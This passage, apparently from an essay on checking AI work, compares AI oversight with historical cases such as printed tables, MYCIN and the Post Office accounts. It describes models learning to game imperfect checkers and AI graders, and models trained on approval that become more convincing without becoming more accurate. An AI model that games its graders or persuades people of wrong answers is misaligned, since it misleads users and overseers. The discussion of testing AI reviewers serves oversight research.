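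These cases suggest a way to divide the work, which *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) describes. People can hand over tasks with a score that anyone can verify, perhaps even to a model they don't trust, and spend the time they save on choosing what to measure. Digital could use XCON in a similar way because an expert could see whether a layout worked. But somebody has to choose the score well. The Post Office also relied on a number, and it wrongly treated every shortfall in its accounts as a real loss.

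### Where the old cases mislead

Printed tables stayed the same while people checked them. When Babbage looked up 57,629, the wrong digits hadn't changed since Vlacq's table was printed. A model in training changes in response to the check, and this can turn a good check into a bad one. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the task is so hard that the model always gets it wrong. If the model makes 50 independent attempts, the checker will accept at least one 92% of the time, and training that rewards accepted answers will teach the model to produce more wrong answers like those.

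Something similar may already be happening with leading models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. That is one commentator's impression, but a 2024 experiment found a similar effect with human graders. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge the answers. After this training, the models were more convincing but no more accurate, and people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming.

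Earlier machines could not explain their answers persuasively. MYCIN's explanations were dull lists of the rules it had used, and nobody had trained it to make doctors agree. A language model's explanation of an answer is more output from the same model and may not describe how the model reached that answer.

The human computers are a better comparison for AI systems than the tables they produced, because people adapt to being checked. Keach and Robbins copied each other's work so that the comparer would find matching results, and some subpostmasters declared cash they did not have so that their accounts would balance. Maskelyne dealt with copying by pairing computers who lived far apart. Separation would not work with two copies of the same model, because they can produce the same wrong answer without communicating.

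The old cases can also make the prospects for overseeing AI look too bleak. Checking usually lagged because it needed skilled people, who were scarce. Now a company can run an AI reviewer on every change for little more than the price of the computing, and AI checking gets cheaper as AI work does. The effect can be large, as in formal proof, where a wait of years shrank to about a day.

People can also test a model in ways they could never test a clerk. They can give it the same case a thousand times with one detail altered, or plant 1,000 known defects in code and count how many an AI reviewer finds. If it finds 850, it misses 15% of defects of that kind. Planted defects may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the miss rate for natural defects could be higher. Still, AECL and the Post Office never had even this much evidence about their software.

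Readers of a printed table had decades to find its errors, but companies replace their AI models every few months, so users have little time to learn one model's faults before the next model introduces different ones. If checking lagged as long as it did for mammogram software, companies would replace their models dozens of times before anyone checked the first. Ohlin updated his parole table every year with new results, and anyone who relies on an AI reviewer will similarly have to repeat the tests with each new version, even if it is supposed to be better.
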